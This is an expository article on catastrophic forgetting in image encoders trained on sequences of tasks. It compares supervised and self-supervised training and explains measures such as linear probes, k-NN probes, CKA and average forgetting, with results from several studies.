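# Forgetting in Self-Supervised and Supervised Representations Under Sequential Training

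## Training an encoder on a sequence of tasks, with and without labels

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The *encoder* (many papers call it the backbone) turns each image into a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, called the image's *features*. The feature vectors that an encoder produces form its *representation* of the data. The *head*, which is the final layer or final few layers, turns features into class predictions. The encoder contains nearly all of the weights and is the part worth reusing. For example, someone who needs a classifier for bird species can take an encoder trained on general photographs, keep its weights fixed, and fit a small new head to its features with a modest number of labelled bird images.

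The many images needed to train an encoder seldom arrive together. *Joint training* uses all the images collected so far at once. *Sequential training*, often called naive fine-tuning in the literature, starts from the weights learned from the previous chunk of data and trains only on the new chunk, without access to older images or any protection for what the network learned from them. In *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021) split ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, into four chunks. By the fourth chunk, sequential training was about four times faster than joint training.

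An encoder trained on a sequence of tasks can forget the earlier ones, because gradient descent changes its weights to lower the loss on the current images. Old images don't contribute to that loss, so nothing keeps the weights near values that worked for them, and accuracy on earlier tasks can fall abruptly. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff did in 1990. Researchers now call it *catastrophic forgetting* or catastrophic interference. Continual learning research tries to train models on changing data without it.

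CIFAR-100 is a convenient test case, with 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, including 500 training images per class. Researchers divide the classes into five tasks of 20, so each task has 10,000 training images. They train the network on one task after another, then test it on the first 20 classes. Joint training on all 50,000 images gives the usual upper reference point. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) reports a similar test, repeated over five runs, in which networks train on all of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and then on five CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each. In the network without protection against forgetting, final accuracy was lower on older tasks.

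A low score on the first 20 classes has two possible causes. The encoder may have lost the features that told those classes apart, or the features may still separate the classes but along different directions, so that the old head no longer fits them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the encoder. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) argues that a fall in task accuracy, the traditional measure, need not mean a less useful representation. One can check this by fitting a new linear classifier to the current features.

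### How the data divides into tasks

Most benchmarks divide a dataset by class, as in the CIFAR-100 example. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) covers the smallest version, CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes. It also covers a sequence in which the labels stay the same and the images change. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into superclasses, and in this sequence the network must predict the superclass in every task, but the classes within each superclass differ between tasks. "Aquatic mammal" might mean dolphins and whales in one task, then otters and seals in the next.

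Hu and colleagues laid out a wider range, from almost no shift to severe shift:

| Sequence | How they built it | Shift between chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | ImageNet images dealt at random into four chunks | negligible |
| Random classes | four chunks of 250 ImageNet classes, chosen at random | moderate |
| Distant classes | four chunks of ImageNet classes, chosen to differ as much as possible in meaning | severe |
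| Domains | five visual domains of the DomainNet dataset, one after another | severe |

The random split imitates data that keeps arriving under the same conditions. The domain sequence is meant to imitate something like driving footage, where the weather and the city change but the object categories, such as cars and pedestrians, stay the same. Papers use "sequential training" for all four of these quite different situations.

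### Training with labels

Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give a compact notation for the set-up. Task number $t$ supplies pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its label. The encoder $f$ maps an image to a vector, the head $h$ maps that vector and the task number to one score per class, and supervised sequential training minimises

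$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(f(x), t),\, y\big)$$

on the current task only. CE is the *cross-entropy* loss, the default for classification. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. With 20 classes, a network that spreads its bets evenly pays $\ln 20$, about 3.0. One that puts 90% on the right answer pays about 0.1.

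The only way to lower this loss is to raise the probability of the right class among the 20 in the current task. A feature that helps only with the other 80 classes does not lower the loss.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised training takes its target from the data itself. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the easiest method to follow from start to finish.

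1. Draw a batch of $N$ images and alter each one twice at random: crop it and resize the crop, distort the colours, blur it. This gives $2N$ *views*.
2. Pass every view through the encoder to get its features, which Chen and colleagues write as $h$.
3. Pass the features through a small extra network to get a shorter vector $z$, with 128 numbers in their default version.
4. Treat two views of one image as a *positive pair*. For either of them, the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are *negatives*.
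5. Adjust all the weights so that positive pairs lie close together and negatives lie far apart.

For a view $i$ with partner $j$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The form is that of cross-entropy again. The "class" to pick out is the partner view, and the wrong answers are all the other views in the batch. A batch of 256 images gives each view one positive and 510 negatives, so an encoder that found every pair equally similar would pay $\ln 511$, about 6.2.

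The choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns. Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to match crops of the same photograph, so a network could do the matching without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this. With some single alterations, the network could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor features.

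SimCLR also treats some pairs in a way that a person with labels would not. In a batch of 256 from a 20-class task, each view has about 25 negatives of its own class, and the loss pushes them away along with everything else. *SupCon*, the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, uses the labels to turn these into positives. With $P(i)$ for the set of all other views in the batch that share view $i$'s label, the loss for view $i$ is

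$$\frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

which averages the SimCLR term over every positive. After this training, Khosla and colleagues freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its features with cross-entropy. SupCon is handy for the comparison with self-supervised training because it has labels and the contrastive form at once. Early reports do not agree on how it behaves in sequence: the 2022 probing study credits plain SupCon training with advantages, particularly over longer sequences, while *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) finds that it almost resembles cross-entropy.

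*Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual self-supervised learning, sorts self-supervised methods into contrastive methods, non-contrastive methods and masked modelling. Five methods besides SimCLR come up repeatedly.

**MoCo** is contrastive, but it takes its negatives from a queue of vectors saved from recent batches, so their number does not depend on the batch size. A second encoder computes the saved vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights, which keeps old and new entries comparable. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used an average that kept 99.9% of the old value at each step.

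**Barlow Twins** (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) uses no negatives, so it must avoid *collapse*, in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every image. All views then match perfectly, but the encoder is useless. The method computes the correlation, across the batch, between each output number for the first views and each output number for the second views, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal mean that the two views agree, and zeros elsewhere mean that no two output numbers carry the same information.

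**SimSiam** passes one view of an image through an extra "predictor" network and trains the output to match the other view, which it treats as a fixed target that receives no gradient (a "stop-gradient"). In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) showed that the stop-gradient prevents collapse. A linear classifier on the features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, which is chance, without it.

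**MAE**, the masked autoencoder, does not use pairs of views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches, run the encoder on the rest, and train a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. They discard the decoder after training.

**I-JEPA** also hides parts of the image but predicts their features instead of their pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the network typically predicts four target blocks from one context block, and a moving-average copy of the encoder computes the target features. It does not use hand-designed alterations such as colour distortion.

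### The projector

The small extra network in SimCLR's third step is a *projector*, a few layers that sit between the encoder and the loss during training and are discarded afterwards. SimCLR, SimSiam, SupCon and Barlow Twins normally have one, and the Barlow Twins projector is large, with three layers of 8,192 units. The first MoCo ended in a single linear layer. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) replaced that layer with a two-layer projector to make MoCo v2, the version that Hu and colleagues trained on their sequences.

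The projector is discarded after training because the loss favors a vector $z$ that is invariant to the alterations, which removes some useful information. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict how far an image had been rotated. Accuracy was 67.6% from the encoder's features and 25.6% from the projector's output, where guessing gives 25%. Much of the information was lost in the projector, so the encoder kept more. MAE's decoder plays a similar role, since a deep enough decoder handles pixel reconstruction and leaves the encoder's features more abstract.

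Plain supervised training has no such buffer between the loss and the encoder. Its head is a single linear layer, so cross-entropy acts almost directly on the encoder's features. Early comparisons of forgetting mostly did not account for this difference.

### The question, and why the first answer was odd

Two copies of one encoder are trained on the same images in the same order, one with labels and one without, and neither is protected against forgetting. After the last task, which copy has kept better features for the early tasks?

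Actual experiments are less clean than this, because removing the labels also changes other things. Chen and colleagues say that SimCLR differs from standard supervised training on ImageNet in the alterations, the nonlinear head and the loss. Training schedules differ too. In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) ran the five-task CIFAR-100 sequence with both kinds of training. They gave self-supervised models 500 passes over each task in batches of 256, and supervised models 100 passes in batches of 64.

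Early studies favoured training without labels. In 2021 Madaan and colleagues called unsupervised representations "surprisingly more robust to catastrophic forgetting", and Hu and colleagues found that self-supervised models consistently lost less performance than supervised ones when trained sequentially instead of jointly. Marczak and colleagues called it "counter-intuitive" that more information should give worse features. The result is surprising because one can always train without using the labels, so having them can't make the best achievable encoder worse.

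That argument is about the best use of labels, though, and cross-entropy is only one use. Labels for task one identify which of 20 classes an image belongs to, but not which features tasks two to five will need. An objective that rewards only the 20-way distinction can do harm that the labels themselves do not. The surprising result could therefore have come from the labels or from the customary way of training on them, and the early experiments could not tell which.

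Plain supervised training tends to keep worse features for early tasks than self-supervised training does on image sequences split by class, and Masip and colleagues still described this as a recurrent observation in 2026. Much of the difference arises because plain supervised training lacks a projector. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, Marczak and colleagues classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space and scored 45.3% for plain supervised training, 54.1% for Barlow Twins and 61.9% for supervised training with a projector. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, however, Barlow Twins still led the supervised network with a projector by 76.2% to 65.9%. The size of any advantage also depends on the kind of sequence, the method used to limit forgetting and whether the score counts how much the encoder learned in the first place.

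## How forgetting in a representation is measured

*Output forgetting* is the fall in accuracy on an old task when the network still uses its old head for that task. This measure is useful when the network will be used as a classifier. It is undefined for a self-supervised encoder, because SimCLR and similar methods never train a class head. To compare training with and without labels, researchers need a test that works on the features alone.

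### Why the old head misleads

Suppose an encoder has two features, one large for dogs and the other large for trucks. The classification head uses the first feature to raise the score for "dog" and the second to raise the score for "truck". If later training swaps the two features, the old head labels every dog a truck and every truck a dog, and accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. The encoder still separates dogs from trucks, so swapping the head's two weights restores 100% accuracy.

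The example is a small version of the permutation argument in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, where Davari, Asadi and colleagues imagine shuffling all the features that enter the heads.

Shuffling is the simplest case. More generally, later training might multiply every feature vector $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$. The old head, with weights $W$, would then compute $WAf(x)$, which is usually meaningless, but a head with weights $WA^{-1}$ would return exactly the original scores. Nothing in sequential training prevents such a change, because the encoder and the task-two head can change together to lower the task-two loss while the task-one head gets no updates.

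Output forgetting adds this kind of rearrangement to any real loss of features.

### The linear probe

A *linear probe* removes the effect of rearrangement by fitting a new head every time. For task one, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train the encoder on task one, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the task-one training images through the encoder and fit a linear classifier to the resulting features.
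3. Record the classifier's accuracy on the task-one test images.
4. Unfreeze the encoder and train it on task two.
5. Freeze it again, discard the first probe, and fit a new one to the same task-one training images, which now have different features.
6. Record the accuracy on the same test images, and repeat after every later task.

Davari and colleagues define *representation forgetting* as the difference between two such accuracies. Let $\theta_a$ be the encoder's weights just after task $a$ and $\theta_b$ its weights at some later point. Then representation forgetting is

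$$T\big(W_a f_{\theta_a}(X_a),\, Y_a\big) - T\big(W_b f_{\theta_b}(X_a),\, Y_a\big)$$

where $X_a$ and $Y_a$ are the images and labels of task $a$, $T$ is the accuracy, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the best linear classifiers for task $a$ on the earlier and the later encoder. The second classifier needs the old task's labelled images, which sequential training does not have. The probe is a diagnostic tool, and fitting it does not change the encoder.

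Old heads and new probes give very different accuracies on the same networks. The table shows three sets of results from Davari and colleagues. In the first two, a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) trains on ImageNet and then on a smaller dataset, either CUB (200 bird species) or Scenes (67 kinds of indoor scene). In the third, a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) trains on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. Every figure is accuracy on the first task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises a network for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy. Replay mixes a few stored old images into later training, here 20 per class.

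| Sequence | Training | Old head, at first | Old head, at the end | New probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then CUB | unprotected | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, then CUB | LwF | 71.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet, then Scenes | unprotected | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, then Scenes | LwF | 71.6% | 65.3% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | unprotected | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
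| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | LwF | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | replay | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the unprotected network's old head ends at 20.8% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A new linear probe on the same encoder reaches 64.8%, recovering 44 of the 61 points the old head lost.

Training methods also differ less when measured with the probe. After training on CUB, LwF scores about 13 points higher than unprotected training with the old head but less than 3 points higher with the probe, so much of what LwF protected was the fit between the encoder and its head.

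Measuring forgetting with the old head alone would also wrongly suggest that wider networks forget as much as narrower ones. Making the ResNet-18 four times as wide barely changed the old head's final accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task, from 20.8% to 21.2%, but raised probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%.

Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 64 by 64 pixel images from ImageNet, Scenes, CUB and Flowers in turn, the longest sequence of natural-image datasets in their study. Old-head accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily along the sequence, while probe accuracy fell much less. Measured by probes, SupCon without any protection against forgetting kept more of its ImageNet accuracy than LwF did. Probes also allow SimCLR to be compared with the supervised methods, since it has no old head to test.

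One weakness of the probe is that an encoder could lose everything specific to a task and still score well above chance. In a two-task split of CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues fitted probes at every depth of a ResNet. Features from the first block already gave 63.5% accuracy on the five classes of task one, where guessing gives 20%. Early layers hold generic information about edges and colours that almost any image network learns.

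A good probe score doesn't show where the information came from, because later tasks may have taught the encoder similar features again. Van de Ven and colleagues similarly warn that a successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. Because of this warning, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) combines probes with two other kinds of evidence.

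### Nearest neighbours and class means

The *k-NN probe* needs no training. It finds the $k$ training images whose features are most similar to the test image's and takes a majority vote of their labels. A common version uses cosine similarity $s$ and weights each vote by $\exp(s/T)$, where $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 0.07$, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with similarity 0.8. Madaan and colleagues scored both their supervised and their unsupervised encoders with k-NN.

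Evaluating an encoder with k-nearest neighbours still requires choosing $k$ and a distance measure. Marczak, Cygert and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, tried six values of $k$ from 5 to 200, each with Euclidean distance and with cosine similarity at six temperatures. They report the best of these 42 probes for each encoder.

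Shuffling or rotating the features does not affect a k-NN probe, because the distances between images stay the same, but stretching them does. If later training multiplies one irrelevant feature by 100, that feature will dominate every distance and the neighbours will change. A linear probe can divide the matching weight by 100 and keep the same accuracy. So k-NN accuracy can in principle fall while linear probe accuracy stays the same. In practice the two tend to agree, and *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* reports similar results from both.

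The *nearest-mean classifier* is simpler still. It averages the features of each class's training images to get one mean per class, then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest mean. After a later task, it can use *frozen* means, saved when the old task ended, to measure drift, meaning how far the old classes have moved in feature space. It can also use *recomputed* means, taken from the old images with the current encoder, to measure how well the classes still separate.

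Marczak and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, using encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100. Plain supervised training reached 55.3% accuracy with frozen means and 66.6% with recomputed means. Barlow Twins reached 48.0% and 62.5%. Supervised training with a projector reached 36.7% and 75.0%, so the encoder that drifted the most also had the most useful features. When the second task was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that looks very different from CIFAR-10, accuracy with frozen means fell to chance for all three.

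Frozen class means matter when old images must still be classified without access to old data. Like an old classification head, they measure encoder quality poorly, because they can fail when the features shift even if the classes are still separable.

Recomputing the class means takes little data. Davari and colleagues stored five random images per class from the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence and used them only after training had finished, to compute the means for an unprotected SupCon encoder. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, compared with 20.8% for the cross-entropy network with its old head and 36.2% for LwF.

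### Similarity between two sets of features

Linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses neither labels nor a classifier. It compares two sets of features for the same images. In studies of forgetting, the two sets usually come from one layer before and after training on a later task. Put the features from before in the rows of a matrix $X$, one row per image, and the features from after in $Y$. Subtract the mean from every column. Then

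$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing networks and showed what the numerator means. For every pair of images, multiply their dot product under $X$ by their dot product under $Y$, then add up the results. CKA is therefore high when images that resembled each other before still resemble each other after. The denominator puts the score between 0 and 1. (Davari and colleagues print the formula with both norms in the denominator squared. That is a slip, since two identical sets of features would then generally not score 1.)

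CKA does not change when the features are shuffled, rotated or all multiplied by the same number, whereas the old head can fail after such changes. Other invertible linear changes do alter CKA. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that any score unaffected by all invertible linear changes gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many features as images.

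Because of that choice, CKA can't distinguish harmless change from harmful change. Suppose an encoder has two uncorrelated features of equal variance. If later training multiplies the first by ten, a new linear head can undo the change, and CKA between before and after is 0.71. If later training deletes the second feature instead, half of the information is permanently lost, but CKA is also 0.71.

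The same problem occurs in real networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* used CKA to compare each layer's representations before and after training on a second task, and located forgetting in the layers closest to the output, where the scores were lowest. Davari and colleagues repeated its two-task CIFAR-10 experiment with linear probes and compared the two measures. The probe column below gives the change in first-task accuracy after training on the second task.

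| Network and block | CKA | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 1 | 0.93 | +1.3 points |
| VGG, block 1 | 0.93 | −1.1 points |
| ResNet, block 4 | 0.31 | −1.1 points |
| ResNet, block 5 | 0.22 | −5.7 points |
| VGG, block 3 | 0.66 | −6.1 points |

Probe accuracy rose in one of the two blocks with a CKA of 0.93 and fell in the other, although changes of about one point may be noise. The mismatch between CKA and probe accuracy is clearer in block 4 of the ResNet, whose features changed almost completely by CKA but lost about one point of probe accuracy. The last VGG block changed much less by CKA but lost six points.

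Encoders trained with different methods can also have the same CKA but different k-NN accuracies. When Marczak and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and then on SVHN, Barlow Twins and supervised training with a projector both ended with a CKA of 0.25 to the CIFAR-10 encoder. The k-NN accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.9% for Barlow Twins and 62.7% for supervised training.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual way of estimating CKA can inflate the score when there are few images, and describes an unbiased estimator that corrects for this. Some published CKA scores also don't measure how much one encoder retained. Madaan and colleagues, for example, computed CKA between two independently trained encoders and found that two unsupervised encoders resembled each other more than two supervised ones did. Their result measures how consistent training is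 from run to run.

### Which classes the probe must tell apart

To interpret a probe's score, the reader needs to know which classes the probe had to choose from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. If the classifier is told which task an image comes from, it only has to tell 8 from 9 on the last task. Otherwise, it must pick one of all ten digits. The paper calls the first setup *multi-head* evaluation and the second *single-head* evaluation. Other papers call them *task-aware* and *task-agnostic*.

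Accuracy over one task's classes is not comparable with accuracy over all classes. The unprotected network's 64.8% on the first CIFAR-100 task was measured over ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Marczak and colleagues report 45.3% for plain supervised training on five-task CIFAR-100, measured over all 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%.

A probe measures forgetting more cleanly when it only has to distinguish classes within one task. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations* restricts every probe to the classes of the task under test, because including all classes seen so far would make the test harder after each task. Accuracy would then fall even if the encoder did not change.

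Probing across all tasks instead measures how good the encoder has become overall, including whether it can distinguish classes it never saw in the same task, such as dolphins and lorries. Marczak and colleagues also included classes from tasks the encoder had not yet been trained on. A single score of this kind can rise while performance on old tasks falls, if the gains on new classes are larger.

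A gap to joint training on such a test isn't all forgetting, either. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, fitted one linear classifier to the frozen features of all the training data and compared four set-ups:

- plain sequential training
- an ensemble that saves a copy of the encoder after every stage and joins the copies' features together, so that it can't forget
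- incremental joint training, which continues from the previous weights but uses all the data so far
- joint training from scratch

The gap between sequential training and the ensemble measures forgetting. The gap between incremental joint training and joint training from scratch measures loss of *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. The remaining gap is between the ensemble and incremental joint training. Hess and colleagues found this gap with both supervised and self-supervised training, even when they split the images into chunks at random. They attributed it to the encoder never being trained on the chunks together.

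Their simplest demonstration uses handwritten digits. The first task is to classify clean images as odd or even, the second is to classify noisy images as small or large, and the test is to classify noisy images as odd or even. The ensemble beat sequential training, and joint training beat the ensemble. The ensemble had kept everything it learned, but its ability to handle noise in the second task did not fully transfer to the first. A large gap between sequential and joint training can therefore overstate how much an encoder forgot.

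### Average forgetting and backward transfer

Papers usually boil a whole sequence down to one number. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training up to task $k$, from either an old head or a probe. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined *backward transfer* over $T$ tasks as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big)$$

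Backward transfer compares each task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network trained on it. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later tasks helped. In one test on rotated digits, a network with no protection against forgetting scored −0.08 after one pass over each task's data and −0.40 after five.

*Average forgetting*, from Chaudhry and colleagues, compares the final accuracy with the best earlier one:

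$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

In a worked example with four tasks, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each later task. Forgetting for the first task is 0.3, the drop from its peak accuracy to its final accuracy. Backward transfer is −0.2, the change from its initial accuracy to its final accuracy, which ignores the rise to 0.8.

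Madaan and colleagues apply average forgetting to k-NN accuracy. Their version takes the maximum over all $T$ checkpoints, including the last, so it can't go below zero. If later tasks improve the features for an old one, as happened with SupCon on some of the sequences that Davari and colleagues tried, forgetting comes out as zero and the improvement doesn't show up.

Both formulas measure only what happens after a task ends. An invented example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose two encoders go through the same sequence, one with labels and one without, and a linear probe tests both on task 3 at three moments:

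| Invented probe accuracy on task 3 | Before training on it | Just after | End of sequence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained with labels | 40% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Encoder trained without labels | 60% | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

By average forgetting or backward transfer, the encoder trained without labels is far more robust, since it lost 8 points on task 3 and the other lost 20. But the encoder trained with labels ends with better features for task 3, and it kept 30 of the 50 points it gained from the task, while the other kept 2 of 10. Relative forgetting accounts for this by measuring the loss as a share of the gain.

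A task's own head can't show how useful an encoder's features are before training on that task, because the head is still random and scores at the level of guessing with any encoder. A probe can score well at that point because features from earlier tasks already help, and this initial advantage can differ between encoders. Chaudhry and colleagues addressed a version of this problem by pairing forgetting with *intransigence*, the gap between a jointly trained network's accuracy on a new task and the sequential network's accuracy on it. Both measures are needed because a network that learns nothing from new tasks has nothing from them to forget.

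### Erased or misaligned?

When probe accuracy falls, the encoder may have erased the information, or it may still hold it in a form that the probe can't use. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change in a feature. The feature can lose *capacity*, by fading or by overlapping with other features, and no later layer can restore it. Or it can keep its capacity but become misaligned with the weights that read it, in which case realigning those weights recovers the lost performance.

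Fitting a new linear probe corrects for any change in the features that a linear map can undo. If a linear map could turn the current features back into the old ones, that map followed by the old probe would be a linear probe on the current features with the old accuracy. So if the best new probe is less accurate than the old one was, no linear map can fully restore the old features. This is the main reason to trust a drop in probe accuracy more than a drop in old-head accuracy. A drop in probe accuracy doesn't show whether the missing information is gone or has become harder to decode.

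In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) looked for forgetting inside the features. They trained ResNet-18 networks with labels on CIFAR-10 in two tasks, on 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet in two tasks, and on Tiny ImageNet in ten tasks of 20 classes. After each task they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that turns a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern, and they treated each entry as a stand-in for a concept. They counted a concept as active if its entry rose above its own average on at least 5% of the task's training images.

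They then fitted a linear map from the current features back to the old ones and sorted the old concepts into four groups. Some were still active. Some were inactive but became active again after the linear map was applied. Others stayed inactive even then, but a classifier could still predict their presence from the current features. The rest counted as lost.

The linear map brought back many of the concepts that seemed to have disappeared. It also restored most of the accuracy of probes fitted before the later task, which agrees with the permutation argument, since those probes are in the same position as an old head. Accuracy recovered fully only for LwF, and part of it stayed missing for unprotected training, replay and a method that protects important weights. A simple nonlinear map did not do significantly better than the linear one, which counts against the idea that the missing part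 was only a more complicated rearrangement.

No concept met the study's very strict definition of lost, which requires the classifier's F1 score to be exactly zero. F1 combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. Filus and colleagues accept that a concept with a very low score may be only marginally recoverable. Over the ten tasks, concepts became steadily harder to predict under unprotected training, and the linear map also recovered slightly less. With LwF, predictability stayed almost constant.

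In these supervised networks, most of what an old head loses is still readable by a linear classifier but no longer aligned with the head. Representation forgetting measures the smaller part that a linear classifier can no longer read, which grows as the sequence gets longer. The study included no self-supervised encoder, so it doesn't show whether training without labels slows the loss of concepts or only the drift.

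## Comparisons on image datasets split by class

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 popularized the claim that encoders trained without labels forget less than encoders trained with them. In all three, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on one group of classes after another and then probed its frozen features. They used different sequences, probes and training schedules, and their results support the claim to quite different degrees.

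### The result on many short tasks

The strongest support comes from Madaan and colleagues (2021). They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, and CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet (ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels) into 20 tasks of five classes each. They ran the k-NN probe on each task separately, so a test image's neighbours came only from its own task. Guessing would score 50% on a CIFAR-10 task and 20% on the others. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence, the average forgetting, and the accuracy after joint training.

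| Dataset | Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | with labels | 82.9% | 14.3 | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 90.1% | 5.4 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 87.7% | 4.1 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | with labels | 61.1% | 31.2 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 75.4% | 10.2 | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Barlow Twins | 72.0% | 9.5 | 87.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | with labels | 53.1% | 33.2 | 91.8% |
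| Tiny-ImageNet | SimSiam | 71.1% | 9.5 | 82.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Barlow Twins | 66.3% | 8.9 | 82.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the encoder trained with labels forgot three times as much as SimSiam. The gaps are far larger than the standard deviation across the three runs behind each sequential figure, which was at most 1.4 points.

The order reversed when the encoders were trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, with supervised features about seven points better than self-supervised ones. Sequential training lowered the supervised encoder's score by 33 points relative to joint training, compared with 11 for SimSiam and 15 for Barlow Twins.

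The supervised encoder also learned more. Adding forgetting to final accuracy gives an encoder's average best score on a task, which on CIFAR-100 is about 91% for supervised training, 85% for SimSiam and 81% for Barlow Twins. The supervised encoder fell behind because it forgot more afterwards. After training on 19 more tasks, it scored 54.7% on the first CIFAR-100 task, while SimSiam scored 70.8%.

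Madaan and colleagues reported further evidence in favour of the self-supervised encoders, including a wider gap when each task had few images and flatter loss landscapes. They also compared feature maps for randomly chosen images, and thought the supervised maps for the first task looked noisy while the SimSiam maps kept recognisable patterns. The k-NN scores are much better evidence than this impression of a few pictures.

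### Accuracy along the sequence

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and tracked accuracy on the first task through the whole sequence. This shows when an encoder loses accuracy, which an average over 20 tasks doesn't. They trained for 50 epochs on each task with one set of image augmentations and fitted a new linear probe as training went on.

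SimCLR naturally began with lower probe accuracy than the supervised encoders, which had been trained on the labels the probe had to predict. Its accuracy dropped at the second task and then stayed nearly flat. Cross-entropy training kept losing accuracy over the first several tasks, even with LwF.

A flat curve can still be a low one. SimCLR gave up less of the first task, but it had less to give up.

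SupCon, which uses labels and a contrastive loss, combined the two patterns. Its probe accuracy on the first task initially dropped, as SimCLR's did, and then slowly recovered, so later tasks were improving its features for that task. After ten tasks, its accuracy on the first task was 70.4%, against 64.8% for cross-entropy. Averaged over all ten tasks, SupCon reached 74.0% and cross-entropy 70.8%. SupCon's lead on the first task shrank from 5.6 points to 3.8 when Davari and colleagues made the network four times as wide.

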